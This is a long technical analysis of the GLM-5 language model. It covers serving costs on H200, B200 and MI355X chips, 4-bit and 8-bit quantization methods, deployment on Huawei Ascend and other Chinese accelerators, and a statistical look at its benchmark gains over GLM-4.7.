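|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | $0.46 | $0.34 | $0.14 |
| 50 | $0.69 | $0.51 | $0.19 |
| 80 | $1.06 | $0.87 | $0.29 |
| 100 | Not reached | $1.28 | $0.38 |

These costs assume $1.41 per hour for an H200 and $1.95 for a B200, with the chips always busy. They are averaged over input and output tokens. Input tokens make up eight ninths of the total and are much cheaper to process. Assigning the entire cost to output tokens would turn $0.51 per million tokens into about $4.60 per million output tokens.

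At 80 tokens per second, the B200 is 1.22 times as cost-effective as the H200 at the same precision. It has 1.67 times the memory bandwidth at 1.38 times the hourly cost, or 1.21 times the bandwidth per dollar. Because the two results are so close, reading weights and cache from memory seems to limit the speed here, rather than arithmetic, in which the B200 has a larger lead.

In May, AMD's MI355X was cheaper than Nvidia's B200 at 8 bits for most speeds, at $0.45 against $0.55 for 55 tokens per second. In a later SemiAnalysis comparison using July prices, the B200 was cheaper, at $0.37 against $0.44 for 51 tokens per second. The MI355X's result had hardly changed, but the B200 had become about a fifth faster and its assumed hourly cost had fallen from $1.95 to $1.73.

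Results for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which connects 72 chips in one rack, are less reliable. One SemiAnalysis page gives about 10,000 tokens per second per chip and a cost of $0.05 per million tokens at 50 tokens per second per user, while SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5 on GB200 NVL72* gives $0.33 at the same speed. SemiAnalysis warns that, for systems that run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips, its comparison pages divide by the number of chips in only one group. The $0.05 figure is therefore not comparable with the costs in the table.

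In SGLang's own test, eight H200s running the 8-bit version generated 118 tokens per second for a single user and 1,215 in total for 100 simultaneous requests, with about 500 input and 500 output tokens each. The average wait for the first token rose from 0.3 seconds with one user to 20.6 seconds with 100 requests.

### Four-bit weights

NVFP4 stores each weight in 4 bits and adds an 8-bit scaling factor for every group of 16 weights, for an average of 4.5 bits per weight. NVIDIA converted only GLM-5's expert layers to this format, including both their weights and the vectors they process. The W4A8 format on Ascend chips keeps those vectors at 8 bits. With NVFP4, the routed experts shrink to about 408 GB, and the whole model fits on four B200s, which have 720 GB of memory combined. The H200 has no hardware for 4-bit arithmetic.

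Much of the two- to threefold saving that SemiAnalysis attributes to lower precision comes from using fewer chips. With four simultaneous requests, eight B200s processed 417 tokens per second per chip at 8 bits and 579 at 4 bits, a gain of 39%. Running the 4-bit model on four chips instead raised throughput to 1,039 tokens per second per chip, because the chips spent less time exchanging results. The 8-bit model doesn't fit on four chips.

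NVIDIA found little loss of quality:

| Test | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 85.8 | 86.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 86.2 | 85.5 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 48.8 | 47.8 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 71.7 | 71.2 |
| HLE (very hard expert questions) | 27.4 | 27.5 |

GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so its drop amounts to one or two answers. But none of the five tests involves a long agent run, where small errors have more time to build up. The hosting company Umans tried the NVFP4 version of the later GLM-5.2 in its own service. That version's published scores were also within about a point of FP8, but Umans concluded in *GLM-5.2 NVFP4* that it was "not worth serving". This is one company's judgement about a different model, but it is a good reason to test the 4-bit GLM-5 on real work before switching.

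### What an individual can run

Unsloth compresses the model much further. Its 2-bit version takes up 241 GB and its 1-bit version 176 GB. They average about 2.6 and 1.9 bits per weight, more than their labels suggest, because Unsloth stores important layers at 8 or 16 bits. The 2-bit version fits on a Mac with 256 GB of memory, or on a PC with a 24 GB graphics card and 256 GB of ordinary memory. NVIDIA's results don't show whether the model keeps its quality with such coarse rounding.

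In **CPU offloading** on a PC, the graphics card handles attention and the other parts that every token uses, while most of the experts stay in ordinary memory and run on the main processor. This works for a mixture of experts because each token needs only a few of them, but ordinary memory is slow, so the card often has to wait. KTransformers reduces the waiting by letting some experts finish late and adding their results at a later layer. LMSYS's *Accelerating Hybrid Inference in SGLang with KTransformers CPU Kernels* (2025), published before GLM-5, reports up to 1.45 times faster generation and a change in accuracy below 0.5%.

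Measured speeds on personal machines are low. oMLX's *GLM-5-4bit_副本*, a user's benchmark on a Mac with an M3 Ultra chip and 512 GB of memory, reports 17.1 tokens per second for a 4-bit version with a context of 1,000 tokens and 12.9 with 16,000, using about 400 GB of memory. The Mac can read roughly 800 GB per second from memory and must read about 23 GB of weights for each token, so no software could exceed about 35 tokens per second. SlavikF's *Performance report UD-Q3_K_XL on RTX 5090 + 384GB DDR5* reports 4.2 tokens per second on a PC for a 3-bit version of GLM-5.2, which is about the same size as GLM-5.

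Processing the prompt is a bigger obstacle to agent work than generating the answer. The Mac processed 120 tokens per second with a 16,000-token context, so a coding agent's 100,000-token first prompt would take at least 14 minutes. At the PC's 15 tokens per second, it would take almost two hours. Later turns can reuse the cache, but every new file or log adds to the wait.

Renting is more practical for most people who want the full model to themselves. SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5 on B200* gives a retail price of $2.60 per chip per hour. At that price, four B200s running the NVFP4 version cost $10.40 per hour, or about $250 per day. Eight B200s, which are enough for the 8-bit version, cost twice as much.

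## Running GLM-5 on Chinese accelerators

*GLM-5* (Zeng and colleagues) reports that the model worked "from the first day" on seven Chinese chip platforms: Huawei Ascend, Moore Threads, Hygon, Cambricon, Kunlunxin, MetaX and Enflame. This claim is about running the finished model, not about which chips trained it. The report describes the work for Ascend in some detail, but it gives no set-up for the other six platforms and no measured speed for any of the seven.

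### What porting a model involves

Any machine with enough memory can store the weights, so most of the work goes into the software. The work starts with kernels, small programs that each carry out an operation on the chip, such as matrix multiplication. Developers usually write kernels for language models in CUDA, which Ascend chips can't run directly. A kernel also has to suit the chip's layout. An Ascend core has a "cube" unit for matrix multiplication, a vector unit for entry-by-entry operations, and an engine that moves data between memories (Yu, 2026, *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*). A fast kernel keeps all three running at once.

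Number formats can differ too. Z.ai publishes 8-bit weights in FP8, whose values are close together near zero and more widely spaced further out. The Ascend versions of GLM-5 use the integer format INT8, whose values are evenly spaced. If the largest value is 1.27, INT8 can represent 0.01 and 0.02 but rounds 0.004 to zero, while FP8 represents 0.004 to within about 6%. Engineers therefore have to convert the model again and check that it still works well.

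GLM-5 is split across many chips, which exchange results in every layer. The NCCL library handles this communication on Nvidia chips, and HCCL does the same on Huawei's Ascend chips. Serving programs such as vLLM also need a plug-in for each make of chip. According to Yu, the Ascend plug-in replaces large parts of vLLM and supports only some of its features, so two options that work together on Nvidia chips may fail together on Ascend.

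GLM-5 was fairly easy to port because it shares its architecture with DeepSeek-V3.2, released in 2025. BestHub's *Unlocking 8‑Hour Autonomous Coding*, an article about Kunlunxin's chips, explains that a model can run on the day of its release if it has no new operations, which would need new kernels. Chip makers that supported DeepSeek-V3.2 already had most of the kernels for GLM-5, which makes Z.ai's claim of first-day support more believable.

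### What is public for each platform

Two chip makers announced support at launch. Moore Threads ran GLM-5 on its MTT S5000 with SGLang and FP8, according to GMT8 Press' *Moore's thread MTT S5000 pioneered the adaptation of GLM-5* (2026). Hygon reported "high throughput and low latency" but gave no figures, according to GMT8 Press' *Hai Guang Information's DCU completes the first launch synchronous adaptation* (2026).

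The most complete instructions are in vLLM's and SGLang's guides for Huawei's Ascend. *Deploying GLM-5 on Baidu Kunlun P800 XPU with vLLM‑Kunlun Plugin*, from Baidu Intelligent Cloud Tech Hub, gives the commands for running an INT8 version across two machines with chips from Kunlunxin, Baidu's chip company.

Some platforms have public instructions only for a later model, GLM-5.2. FlagOS, an open-source software stack, supports it on chips from MetaX, Hygon, Moore Threads and Alibaba's T-Head, which isn't one of Z.ai's seven platforms. The FlagOS commands for Moore Threads spread the model over two servers with eight cards each. They don't use FlagOS's own kernels for five operations, including matrix multiplication, presumably because the chip maker's versions work better.

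| Platform | Chip or server | Number format | Software | Instructions | Measured speed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend | Atlas 800 A2 and A3, Ascend 950DT | 4, 8 and 16 bits | vLLM-Ascend, SGLang | Yes | – | vLLM, SGLang |
| Moore Threads | MTT S5000 | FP8 | SGLang | GLM-5.2 only | GLM-5.2 only, for reading prompts | GMT8 Press, FlagOS, Moore Threads |
| Hygon | DCU (BW1000 for GLM-5.2) | – | DTK | GLM-5.2 only | – | GMT8 Press, FlagOS |
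| Kunlunxin | P800 | INT8 | vLLM-Kunlun | Yes | – | Baidu Intelligent Cloud Tech Hub |
| MetaX | C550 for GLM-5.2 | – | FlagOS for GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.2 only | – | FlagOS |
| Cambricon | – | – | – | – | – | Zeng and colleagues |
| Enflame | – | – | – | – | – | Zeng and colleagues |

A dash marks a detail missing from these sources, though the chip makers may have published it elsewhere. Anyone with the hardware can check the claims about Ascend and Kunlunxin, but the evidence that GLM-5 runs on Cambricon and Enflame chips is mainly Z.ai's own statements.

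### Fitting GLM-5 onto one Ascend server

Zeng and colleagues describe running GLM-5 on a single Atlas 800T A3 server. They used Huawei's msModelSlim tool to store the experts' weights in 4 bits and the attention and ordinary feed-forward weights in 8 bits. The activations, which are the values the weights multiply, use 8 bits throughout. The format for the experts is called W4A8 and the format for the rest is called W8A8, but the whole mixed version is also known as W4A8.

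openEuler (2026), an operating-system project that Huawei started, lists the server with 16 chips of 64 GB each, or 1,024 GB in total. The table shows how much of that the weights take up, without scaling factors. The last row assumes that the software may use 95% of each chip's memory, as in vLLM's commands.

| | 16 bits | W8A8 | W4A8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts, including those in the MTP layer | 1,469 GB | 734 GB | 367 GB |
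| Everything else | 39 GB | 19 GB | 19 GB |
| Total | 1,508 GB | 754 GB | 387 GB |
| Weights per chip | 94 GB | 47 GB | 24 GB |
| Left on each chip | – | 14 GB | 37 GB |

W4A8 stores the experts in 4 bits, which saves 367 GB compared with 8-bit weights. That saving is necessary for long inputs. Zeng and colleagues present W4A8 as the way to fit the model onto one server, but the 8-bit weights, at 754 GB, would also have fitted.

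The reason is the size of the KV cache, which takes up about 100 KB per token, or 20 GB for 200,000 tokens. vLLM's set-up uses tensor parallelism across all 16 chips, so each chip needs its own copy of the cache. Each chip has 37 GB left with W4A8, which is enough, but only 14 GB with W8A8, and the software needs some of that for temporary results.

The published settings match this calculation. The table lists the settings from vLLM's *GLM-5/GLM-5.1*, plus the entry for the newer Ascend 950DT from vLLM's *GLM-5 & GLM-5.1*.

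| Hardware | Total memory | Weights | Context length in the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Atlas 800 A2 (8 chips) | 512 GB | W4A8 | 32,768 |
| One Atlas 800 A3 (16 chips) | 1,024 GB | W8A8 | 40,960 |
| One Atlas 800 A3 | 1,024 GB | W4A8 | 200,000 |
| Two Atlas 800 A3 | 2,048 GB | W8A8 | 200,000 |
| Two Atlas 800 A3 | 2,048 GB | 16 bits | 8,192 |
| Ascend 950DT (8 chips) | 768 GB | W4A4 | 202,752 |

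The 4-bit experts are necessary on the smaller A2 server because 8-bit weights exceed its memory. The 950DT version also reduces the vectors to 4 bits. It uses MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format in which small groups of numbers share a scaling factor.

### Rotating away the outliers

A 4-bit integer has so few possible values that one large weight can make the weights quantized with it much less precise. Suppose the four weights (0.80, 0.04, −0.04, 0) share a scaling factor, and the integers run from −7 to 7. The step size has to be 0.80/7 ≈ 0.114 to reach the largest weight, so 0.04 and −0.04 both round to zero.

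QuaRot, a published method that Zeng and colleagues used, spreads such outliers over many entries by rotating the vectors. A rotation R leaves every product unchanged if it applies to both sides:

w·x = (Rw)·(Rx)

One rotation adds and subtracts the four weights in different patterns and halves the results, which turns w into (0.40, 0.36, 0.44, 0.40). The largest entry is now 0.44, so the step size shrinks to 0.063, and the total squared rounding error falls from 0.0032 to 0.0013. Engineers can build most of the rotations into the weights before deployment, so they add little computation when the model runs. The method also removes outliers from the vectors x, which helps with 8-bit activations.

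Zeng and colleagues also used an algorithm called Flex_AWQ_SSZ to calibrate the scaling factors. They don't explain it, but its name refers to AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization). Before rounding, AWQ enlarges the weights that multiply large inputs and shrinks those inputs by the same factor. This keeps the product the same and reduces the effect of rounding errors in the most influential weights.

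They report no "significant accuracy loss" from the compression but publish no scores to support this. NVIDIA's good results with its own 4-bit version don't show that this compression preserves accuracy, because NVIDIA's version uses a different format with its own scaling factors.

### Three fused kernels

A fused kernel combines several operations, so the chip doesn't have to write intermediate results to memory and read them back. Zeng and colleagues describe three fused kernels for Ascend chips.

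**Lightning Indexer** is a fused kernel that computes the indexer's scores, applies ReLU and selects the top tokens. With 200,000 earlier tokens and 32 indexer heads, each new token produces 6.4 million dot products per layer. At two bytes each, separate kernels would write about 13 MB per layer and read it back, or about 1 GB each way over all 78 layers. The fused kernel can keep them in the chip's small internal memory. It also loads the next keys while processing the current ones.

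**Sparse Flash Attention** then computes the main attention over the 2,048 selected tokens, which are slow to fetch because they are scattered across the cache. The kernel fetches tokens and computes attention in parallel, so computation can start before all the tokens have arrived.

**MLAPO** fuses 13 small operations that prepare the data for attention into one kernel. This reduces the number of kernel starts per token from more than 1,000 to 78, one per layer. It also uses the vector and cube units at the same time, for instance normalising one part of the data while multiplying another.

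MLAPO may not help the W4A8 deployment that Zeng and colleagues describe. The newer vLLM guide recommends MLAPO for W8A8 but warns that "w4a8 may not benefit". MLAPO also uses additional memory, and vLLM's command for running W4A8 on one server omits it.

### Scheduling and other settings

After each step, the chip sends the chosen tokens to the server's main processor, which prepares the next step. If the chip works for 30 milliseconds and then waits 5 for the processor, it is idle for a seventh of the time. Asynchronous scheduling can remove most of that wait by having the processor prepare the next step while the chip is still sending the previous results.

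Z.ai also used FlashComm, which changes how chips combine their partial results. Normally, an operation called AllReduce gives every chip the complete sum for every token. With FlashComm, each of the 16 chips first receives the complete sums for only a sixteenth of the tokens, continues processing those tokens, and shares the results later. The chips transfer about the same amount of data, but they avoid some duplicate work and can calculate during the transfers. According to the vLLM project, this mainly helps with processing prompts.

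Other features arrived later. The set-up in Zeng and colleagues' report includes multi-token prediction (MTP), but the W4A8 weights that openEuler linked to two weeks after the release lacked the MTP layer. vLLM's current commands configure the model to draft three tokens at a time. The vLLM guide also covers running prefill and decode on separate servers, which SGLang's Ascend guide lists as "Not tested yet".

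The commands in the newer vLLM guide turn on IndexCache with a frequency of 4, which appears to keep only every fourth indexer. Bai and colleagues found that this fixed pattern lowers GLM-5's long-context scores far more than keeping a carefully chosen quarter of the indexers. The guide explains how to run an accuracy test but gives no scores, so users who care about accuracy on long inputs may want to compare results with the setting turned off.

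### INT4 training and the Ascend version

Z.ai also prepared GLM-5 for low precision during training. Zeng and colleagues used INT4 **quantization-aware training** (QAT) in the supervised fine-tuning stage. In the usual form of this method, the software keeps a precise copy of each weight w but calculates with a rounded version:

ŵ = s × round(w / s)

Here s is the step size. Rounding has no useful gradient, since a tiny change in w usually leaves ŵ the same. The software therefore computes the gradient for ŵ and applies it to w as if there were no rounding. For example, with a step size of 0.05, a weight of 0.184 acts as 0.20. If updates gradually lower it to 0.174, it starts to act as 0.15. Training can thus find weights that work well after rounding.

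Z.ai wrote one quantization kernel for both training and the later conversion of the weights, and Zeng and colleagues report that its results in the two stages match bit for bit. Without this match, a weight close to the boundary between two values could round one way in training and the other way in use.

Zeng and colleagues describe this training and the Ascend version in different parts of the report and don't connect the two. In the Ascend part, they mention only tools that compress a model after training. The training may still have helped, since a model trained to tolerate rounding errors could tolerate those on Ascend as well. But QuaRot rotates the weights before rounding them, so the rounding errors differ from those in fine-tuning.

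It is also unclear how much of the effect remained in the released model. Three rounds of reinforcement learning and a round of distillation followed fine-tuning, and Zeng and colleagues do not mention using INT4 training in any of them. The best test would be to compress two versions of GLM-5, one fine-tuned with INT4 training and one without, and compare their scores.

### One server against two

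Zeng and colleagues conclude that GLM-5 performs about as well on a single Chinese server as on "dual-GPU international clusters", while halving deployment costs for long sequences. They don't name the GPUs in those clusters or give any speeds, prices, input lengths or numbers of users.

A version of the claim on Futu, a brokerage's news site, compares the cost with that of "dual H100 setups" and limits the saving to long inputs with low latency. The phrase probably refers to two servers with eight H100s each, which SGLang recommends for the 8-bit version. Two H100 chips have only 160 GB of memory in total, too little to hold GLM-5 even at 4 bits.

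Under that interpretation, comparable performance is plausible. By commonly quoted figures, the Atlas server can read about 26 TB per second from memory, and 16 H100s can read about 54 TB per second. With many users, each pass has to read most of the weights. For the main model, that takes roughly 382 GB / 26 TB per second = 15 milliseconds on the Atlas server with W4A8, and 744 GB / 54 TB per second = 14 milliseconds on the H100s with 8-bit weights. These estimates leave out the cache, the arithmetic and the communication between chips, any of which could change the result.

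But the comparison would then mix two changes, a different chip and a smaller model. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory, so they can also hold the 387 GB of weights. They can't calculate in 4 bits, but software can store the weights in 4 bits and convert them for the calculation. One H100 server also reads data about as fast as the Atlas server. If the baseline was two H100 servers, much of the 50% saving may therefore come from quantization, which would also let H100 users run the model on one server.

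A convincing comparison would run the same 4-bit model on one server of each kind and report the cost per token at the same speed per user. SemiAnalysis does this for Nvidia and AMD chips. For Ascend, both vLLM guides give detailed settings but no measured speeds.

### Measurements of related models

Yu's field study is the closest independent account of work on Ascend. It used a server with 16 Ascend 910 chips to run two models based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Like GLM-5, these models have a mixture of experts, sparse attention and multi-token prediction. Yu had to make 12 changes to the vLLM plug-in before both worked properly. The version with image input then matched or exceeded its reference scores, so the hardware could produce correct results.

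Reliability was worse. Chip errors sometimes stopped the serving process under sustained load. Yu recommends a program that detects when this happens and restarts the process. Multi-token prediction was the least stable feature in the study.

Some of these problems don't apply to GLM-5. Several of the changes dealt with image input, which GLM-5 doesn't have, or with splitting layers between groups of chips, which the single-server set-up doesn't need. The study also used a version of the plug-in that predates GLM-5 support. The study is therefore better evidence of the engineering effort than of GLM-5's current reliability.

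A chip maker can truthfully announce support for a model once it runs correctly on the company's hardware, even if it could run much faster. For example, in *Automatic Model-Hardware Co-Adaptation for Heterogeneous AI Accelerators* (2026), an AI agent ported DeepSeek V4 Flash to Hygon's K100AI card. The first correct version took 112.7 milliseconds per token for a single user with a 128,000-token context. Optimization reduced this to 42.6 milliseconds, raising the speed from 9 to 23 tokens per second.

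Moore Threads has published GLM-5.2 speeds only for prefill. Its *MTT S5000 Prefill-as-a-Service 技术白皮书* (2026) describes a test that used two servers with eight S5000s each to read prompts and four more for decoding. The model generated only one token per prompt, and the median wait for that token had to stay below six seconds. The middle column shows the published speed per prefill server.

| Prompt length | Prompt tokens per second | Newly computed tokens per second |
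|---|---|---|
| 64K | 95,920 | 9,592 |
| 128K | 75,028 | 7,503 |
| 300K | 58,412 | 5,841 |
| 400K | 44,206 | 4,421 |

The values in the last column are much smaller because 90% of each prompt was already in the cache, so the server had to compute only the remaining 10%. Those tokens could still attend to the whole prompt. A cached share this high is realistic for a coding agent that keeps adding to one long conversation, but not for a user who uploads a new document.

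The test doesn't measure how fast the S5000 generates answers, the phase called decode. For decode, Moore Threads proposes a different GPU with faster memory. This is sensible, since prefill depends mostly on arithmetic speed and decode mostly on memory speed. The white paper calls the second GPU "GPU A*" and shows it running CUDA, so it is probably from Nvidia. If so, the company's recommended system for GLM-5.2 isn't fully Chinese. The white paper also estimates monthly revenue of about 564,000 yuan per server at full load, without subtracting hardware or electricity costs.

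### GLM-5.3-Flash on Chinese chips

In August 2026, Z.ai announced that Ox Alpha, the anonymous preview of GLM-5.3-Flash, had run entirely on Chinese AI chips. All About Industries quotes the company as saying that hardware efficiency and cost per token had reached "a level comparable to that of standard Nvidia GPUs", and reports that the model ran on more than 100,000 chips.

This is better evidence than a first-day announcement because real users sent the requests. But GLM-5.3-Flash is much easier to serve than GLM-5, so comparable costs for it don't imply comparable costs for GLM-5. It has 320 billion parameters and uses 18 billion per token, less than half of GLM-5's 40 billion. Most of its layers use linear attention, so its cache is also far smaller.

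Z.ai didn't name the chip makers. According to All About Industries, analysts suspect a mix of chips that includes Huawei's Ascend. The quoted statement also doesn't identify the Nvidia GPU used for comparison, and the result could be very different for an H20 than for a B200. A useful comparison would also need the precision, the input lengths, the speed per user, and the prices of chips and electricity.

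Low costs are hard to reconcile with 100,000 chips if all of them served Ox Alpha. Pony Alpha, the preview of GLM-5, processed about 40 billion tokens on its first day. If Ox Alpha had processed ten times as many per day, each chip would have handled only 46 tokens per second. SemiAnalysis measured more than 400 tokens per second per chip for the larger GLM-5 on B200s, with only four simultaneous requests. Unless Ox Alpha's traffic was far higher than assumed here, 100,000 is more likely the number of chips available to Z.ai, or the size of a cluster that also did other work.

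The model's price is a weak check on the cost claim. Z.ai charges $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, which averages $0.19 per million at eight input tokens per output token. SemiAnalysis' lowest 8-bit cost for GLM-5 on B200s was $0.34 per million with the same mix, or about $0.15 when scaled down by the number of active parameters. The price is consistent with costs close to those on Nvidia chips, but Z.ai could also be selling below cost to attract users.

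Alderson argues in *What GLM-5.3 Flash running on Chinese hardware actually means* that running models without Nvidia is no longer unusual, since AMD, Google and Amazon also have competitive chips for it. He thinks the main obstacle for Chinese chip makers is manufacturing, because they lack a workable source of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines used to produce the most advanced chips. Even if Z.ai's cost comparison is right, it doesn't show that China can make enough of these chips or keep up with Nvidia's next generations.

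## What improved over GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.7

GLM-5 replaced GLM-4.7, the previous flagship, which still used GLM-4.5's architecture. Nearly all published comparisons are with GLM-4.7, so they show the combined effect of a larger, redesigned base model and newer post-training (the fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation applied to it).

Further training can raise scores a lot without a new architecture. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs in Python projects, Z.ai reported 64.2% for GLM-4.5 and 73.8% for GLM-4.7. GLM-5 scored four points higher than GLM-4.7.

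### Z.ai's own tests

The table shows selected results from the technical report *GLM-5*. The agent program named in some rows gives the model tools and returns the output of the model's commands.

| Test | Task | GLM-4.7 | GLM-5 | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real bugs | 73.8 | 77.8 | OpenHands agent, 200K context |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | The same in other programming languages | 66.7 | 73.3 | As above |
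| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Complete tasks on a command line | 41.0 | 56.2 | Terminus-2 agent, two-hour limit |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | As above | 32.8 | 56.2 | Claude Code agent, no time limit |
| CyberGym | Trigger security flaws in real programs | 23.5 | 43.2 | Claude Code agent, no web access |
| MCP-Atlas | Use external tools in several steps | 52.0 | 67.8 | 500 public tasks |
| τ²-Bench | Handle customer service requests | 87.4 | 89.7 | Adjusted prompts and tasks |
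| Vending-Bench 2 | Run a simulated vending business for a year | $2,377 | $4,432 | Run by Andon Labs |
| LongBench v2 | Answer questions about long texts | 59.1 | 64.5 | – |
| HLE | Very hard expert questions | 24.8 | 30.5 | Text questions only |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 85.7 | 86.0 | – |
| IMO-AnswerBench | Olympiad mathematics | 82.0 | 82.5 | – |
| AIME 2026 I | Competition mathematics | 92.9 | 92.7 | – |

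Zeng and colleagues report an average gain over GLM-4.7 of about 20% across eight benchmarks. That average depends heavily on the choice of tests, because the relative gain ranges from 3% on τ²-Bench to 86% on Vending-Bench 2.

The largest gains are on tasks that require tools and many steps, which Z.ai emphasised in GLM-5's post-training. Mathematics and science scores barely changed. On AIME, all the models in Z.ai's comparison score between 90.6 and 93.3, so there is little left to gain. On GPQA Diamond, GLM-5 did not improve even though it had room to, since Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 both score about 92.

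The HLE score rose by 5.7 points, perhaps because a larger model can store more specialist facts. The gain on LongBench v2 can't come from a longer context window, since GLM-4.7's window was the same length.

### Who ran the tests, and what they changed

Z.ai ran most of these tests itself. Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench 2, ran that one independently, according to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5*.

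Z.ai changed some of the standard tests. In τ²-Bench, the language model playing the customer sometimes ended the conversation too early, so Z.ai added instructions to prevent this in the retail and telecom tasks. It also adopted Anthropic's proposed corrections to the airline tasks. For MCP-Atlas, it raised the time limit from four to ten minutes per task and retested all the models. These changes are reasonable, but they make the scores hard to compare with results published elsewhere.

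For SWE-bench, Z.ai wrote an instruction prompt tailored to GLM-5. Zeng and colleagues don't say whether GLM-4.7 also got a tailored prompt. The choice of agent program and prompt can matter as much as the difference between the two models. In February 2026, the SWE-bench team tested many models with one simple agent. According to Willison, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in that test, about four points below the 80.9% in Z.ai's table.

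On the standard version of Terminal-Bench 2.0, GLM-5 scored 56.2 with both Terminus-2 and Claude Code, while GLM-4.7 scored eight points lower with Claude Code than with Terminus-2. This suggests that GLM-5 depends less on a particular agent program. Z.ai also tested GLM-5 on a corrected version with fewer ambiguous instructions, where it scored 60.7 and 61.1 with the two agents. GLM-4.7 has no score on that version, so the two models can only be compared on the standard one.

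Z.ai's later model card for GLM-5.1 lists different scores for GLM-5. According to SemiAnalysis, the card gives GLM-5 48.3 on CyberGym, up from 43.2 originally, and 69.2 on MCP-Atlas, up from 67.8. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks, so a five-point difference is unlikely to be chance and probably reflects a change in the test conditions. But the improvement of about 20 points over GLM-4.7 is far too large to explain this way.

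The improvement on SWE-bench Verified is less certain. The four-point gain amounts to 20 of the 500 problems. If the two models had worked on separate random samples of bugs, the standard error of that difference (the typical size of a chance variation) would be about 2.7 points. Testing both on the same bugs makes the comparison more precise, by an amount that depends on the results for individual problems.

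### Fresh bugs on SWE-rebench

The most demanding test in the technical report is SWE-rebench, which uses newly collected GitHub issues and runs every model with the same agent. Zeng and colleagues reproduce the January 2026 results, which cover 48 tasks according to AI-Radar. The leaderboard has since added a February round with 57 tasks (SWE-rebench, 2026).

| Round | Model | Attempts that succeeded | Standard error | Tasks solved at least once in five attempts |
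|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | GLM-4.7 | 41.3% | 2.12 | 56.3% |
| January | GLM-5 | 42.1% | 1.21 | 50.0% |
| February | GLM-4.7 | 58.7% | 0.74 | 70.2% |
| February | GLM-5 | 62.8% | 0.86 | 70.2% |

In January, five attempts at each of 48 tasks make 240 attempts per model. GLM-5 succeeded in 101 of them and GLM-4.7 in 99. The standard error of the difference is

√(1.21² + 2.12²) = 2.44 points

GLM-5's lead of 0.8 points is a third of that. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about three quarters of the time. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −4.0 to +5.6 points, so the January result is compatible with a modest improvement, no change or a modest decline.

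GLM-4.7 solved 27 tasks at least once in five attempts, and GLM-5 solved 24. That difference could easily be chance, so it isn't good evidence of a decline either.

The difference is clearer in February, when GLM-5 led by 4.1 points with a standard error of 1.13, which is very unlikely to be chance on these 57 tasks. Both models solved 40 tasks at least once, so GLM-5 led because it succeeded more consistently, not because it solved more tasks. Weighting the two rounds by their number of tasks gives an average lead of 2.6 points, about twice its standard error.

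These standard errors seem to cover only the variation between repeated attempts. With 48 tasks, the choice of bugs alone would give each model's score a standard error of about 7 points. A different set of bugs could therefore change the gap by more than the reported errors suggest, although testing both models on the same bugs should limit this effect.

### Why the January gap was so small

Chance may explain most of the four-point gain on SWE-bench Verified. The gain lies within the January interval, and the February gap is nearly the same size.

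The test set-up may also have lowered GLM-5's score. Z.ai's SWE-bench runs used the tailored prompt and a 200,000-token context. SWE-rebench used a common prompt and, in January, stopped every attempt after 80 steps. For February, it removed that limit and the demonstrations in the prompt, and listed the names of functions that the hidden tests call directly. Any of these changes could have helped GLM-5 more than GLM-4.7, but the tasks changed too, so the effects can't be separated.

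Memorisation is another possibility. SWE-bench Verified has been public for more than two years, and GLM-5's mid-training included millions of GitHub issues with their fixes. GLM-4.7 may have trained on the same material, but a model with twice as many parameters could memorise more of it. That would widen the gap on old bugs but not on new ones. The February result makes this explanation less necessary, though it doesn't rule it out.

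Zeng and colleagues conclude from the January round of SWE-rebench that GLM-5 "can effectively generalize to new SWE problems". This is fair, since it solved 42% of them, but the results provide no evidence that it improved on GLM-4.7. Their table leaves out Kimi K2 Thinking, which had the highest score of any open-weight model that month, at 43.8%, according to SWE-rebench. In February, GLM-5 ranked first among open-weight models and third overall.

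### Single requirements and whole projects

Z.ai's own test suite, CC-Bench-V2, shows much larger gains. It covers building web interfaces, changing server software and working on long tasks in large repositories. The suite is private, so nobody outside the company can repeat the tests.

The web interface tests have 220 tasks with 949 requirements, such as rejecting an empty field in a form. After the model builds a project, a judge agent (Claude Sonnet 4.5 running in Claude Code) reads the code, clicks through the running page, takes screenshots and decides whether the project meets each requirement. React and Vue in the table are frameworks for building web interfaces.

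| Test | Measure | GLM-4.7 | GLM-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | Requirements met | 64.9% | 76.3% | 82.2% |
| HTML | Whole tasks finished | 35.4% | 38.9% | 52.2% |
| React | Requirements met | 49.4% | 71.0% | 70.7% |
| React | Whole tasks finished | 17.2% | 34.6% | 39.7% |
| Vue | Requirements met | 53.8% | 77.1% | 74.3% |
| Vue | Whole tasks finished | 24.5% | 32.7% | 46.9% |
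| Server software | Tasks passing all tests | 19.6% | 25.8% | 26.9% |
| Large repositories | Relevant file found | 47.8% | 65.6% | 64.5% |
| Chained changes | Tasks solved | 43.0% | 52.3% | 61.6% |

A task counts as finished only if it meets every requirement, so the second figure must be lower. If failures were independent, a model with a 76% chance of meeting each of about four requirements per task would finish roughly a third of its tasks.

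In Vue, GLM-5 meets slightly more requirements than Claude Opus 4.5 but finishes far fewer whole tasks, so its failures must be spread over more projects. Suppose two models each fail 10 of 40 requirements across ten projects. The first fails one requirement in every project and finishes none, while the second's failures are all in three projects, so it finishes the other seven. A user who wants a working product would prefer the second model.

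The Hugging Face article *GLM-5* quotes 74.8% "end-to-end correctness" for GLM-5 on this suite. This is the average share of requirements met in HTML, React and Vue. GLM-5 fully completed only 35% of the tasks.

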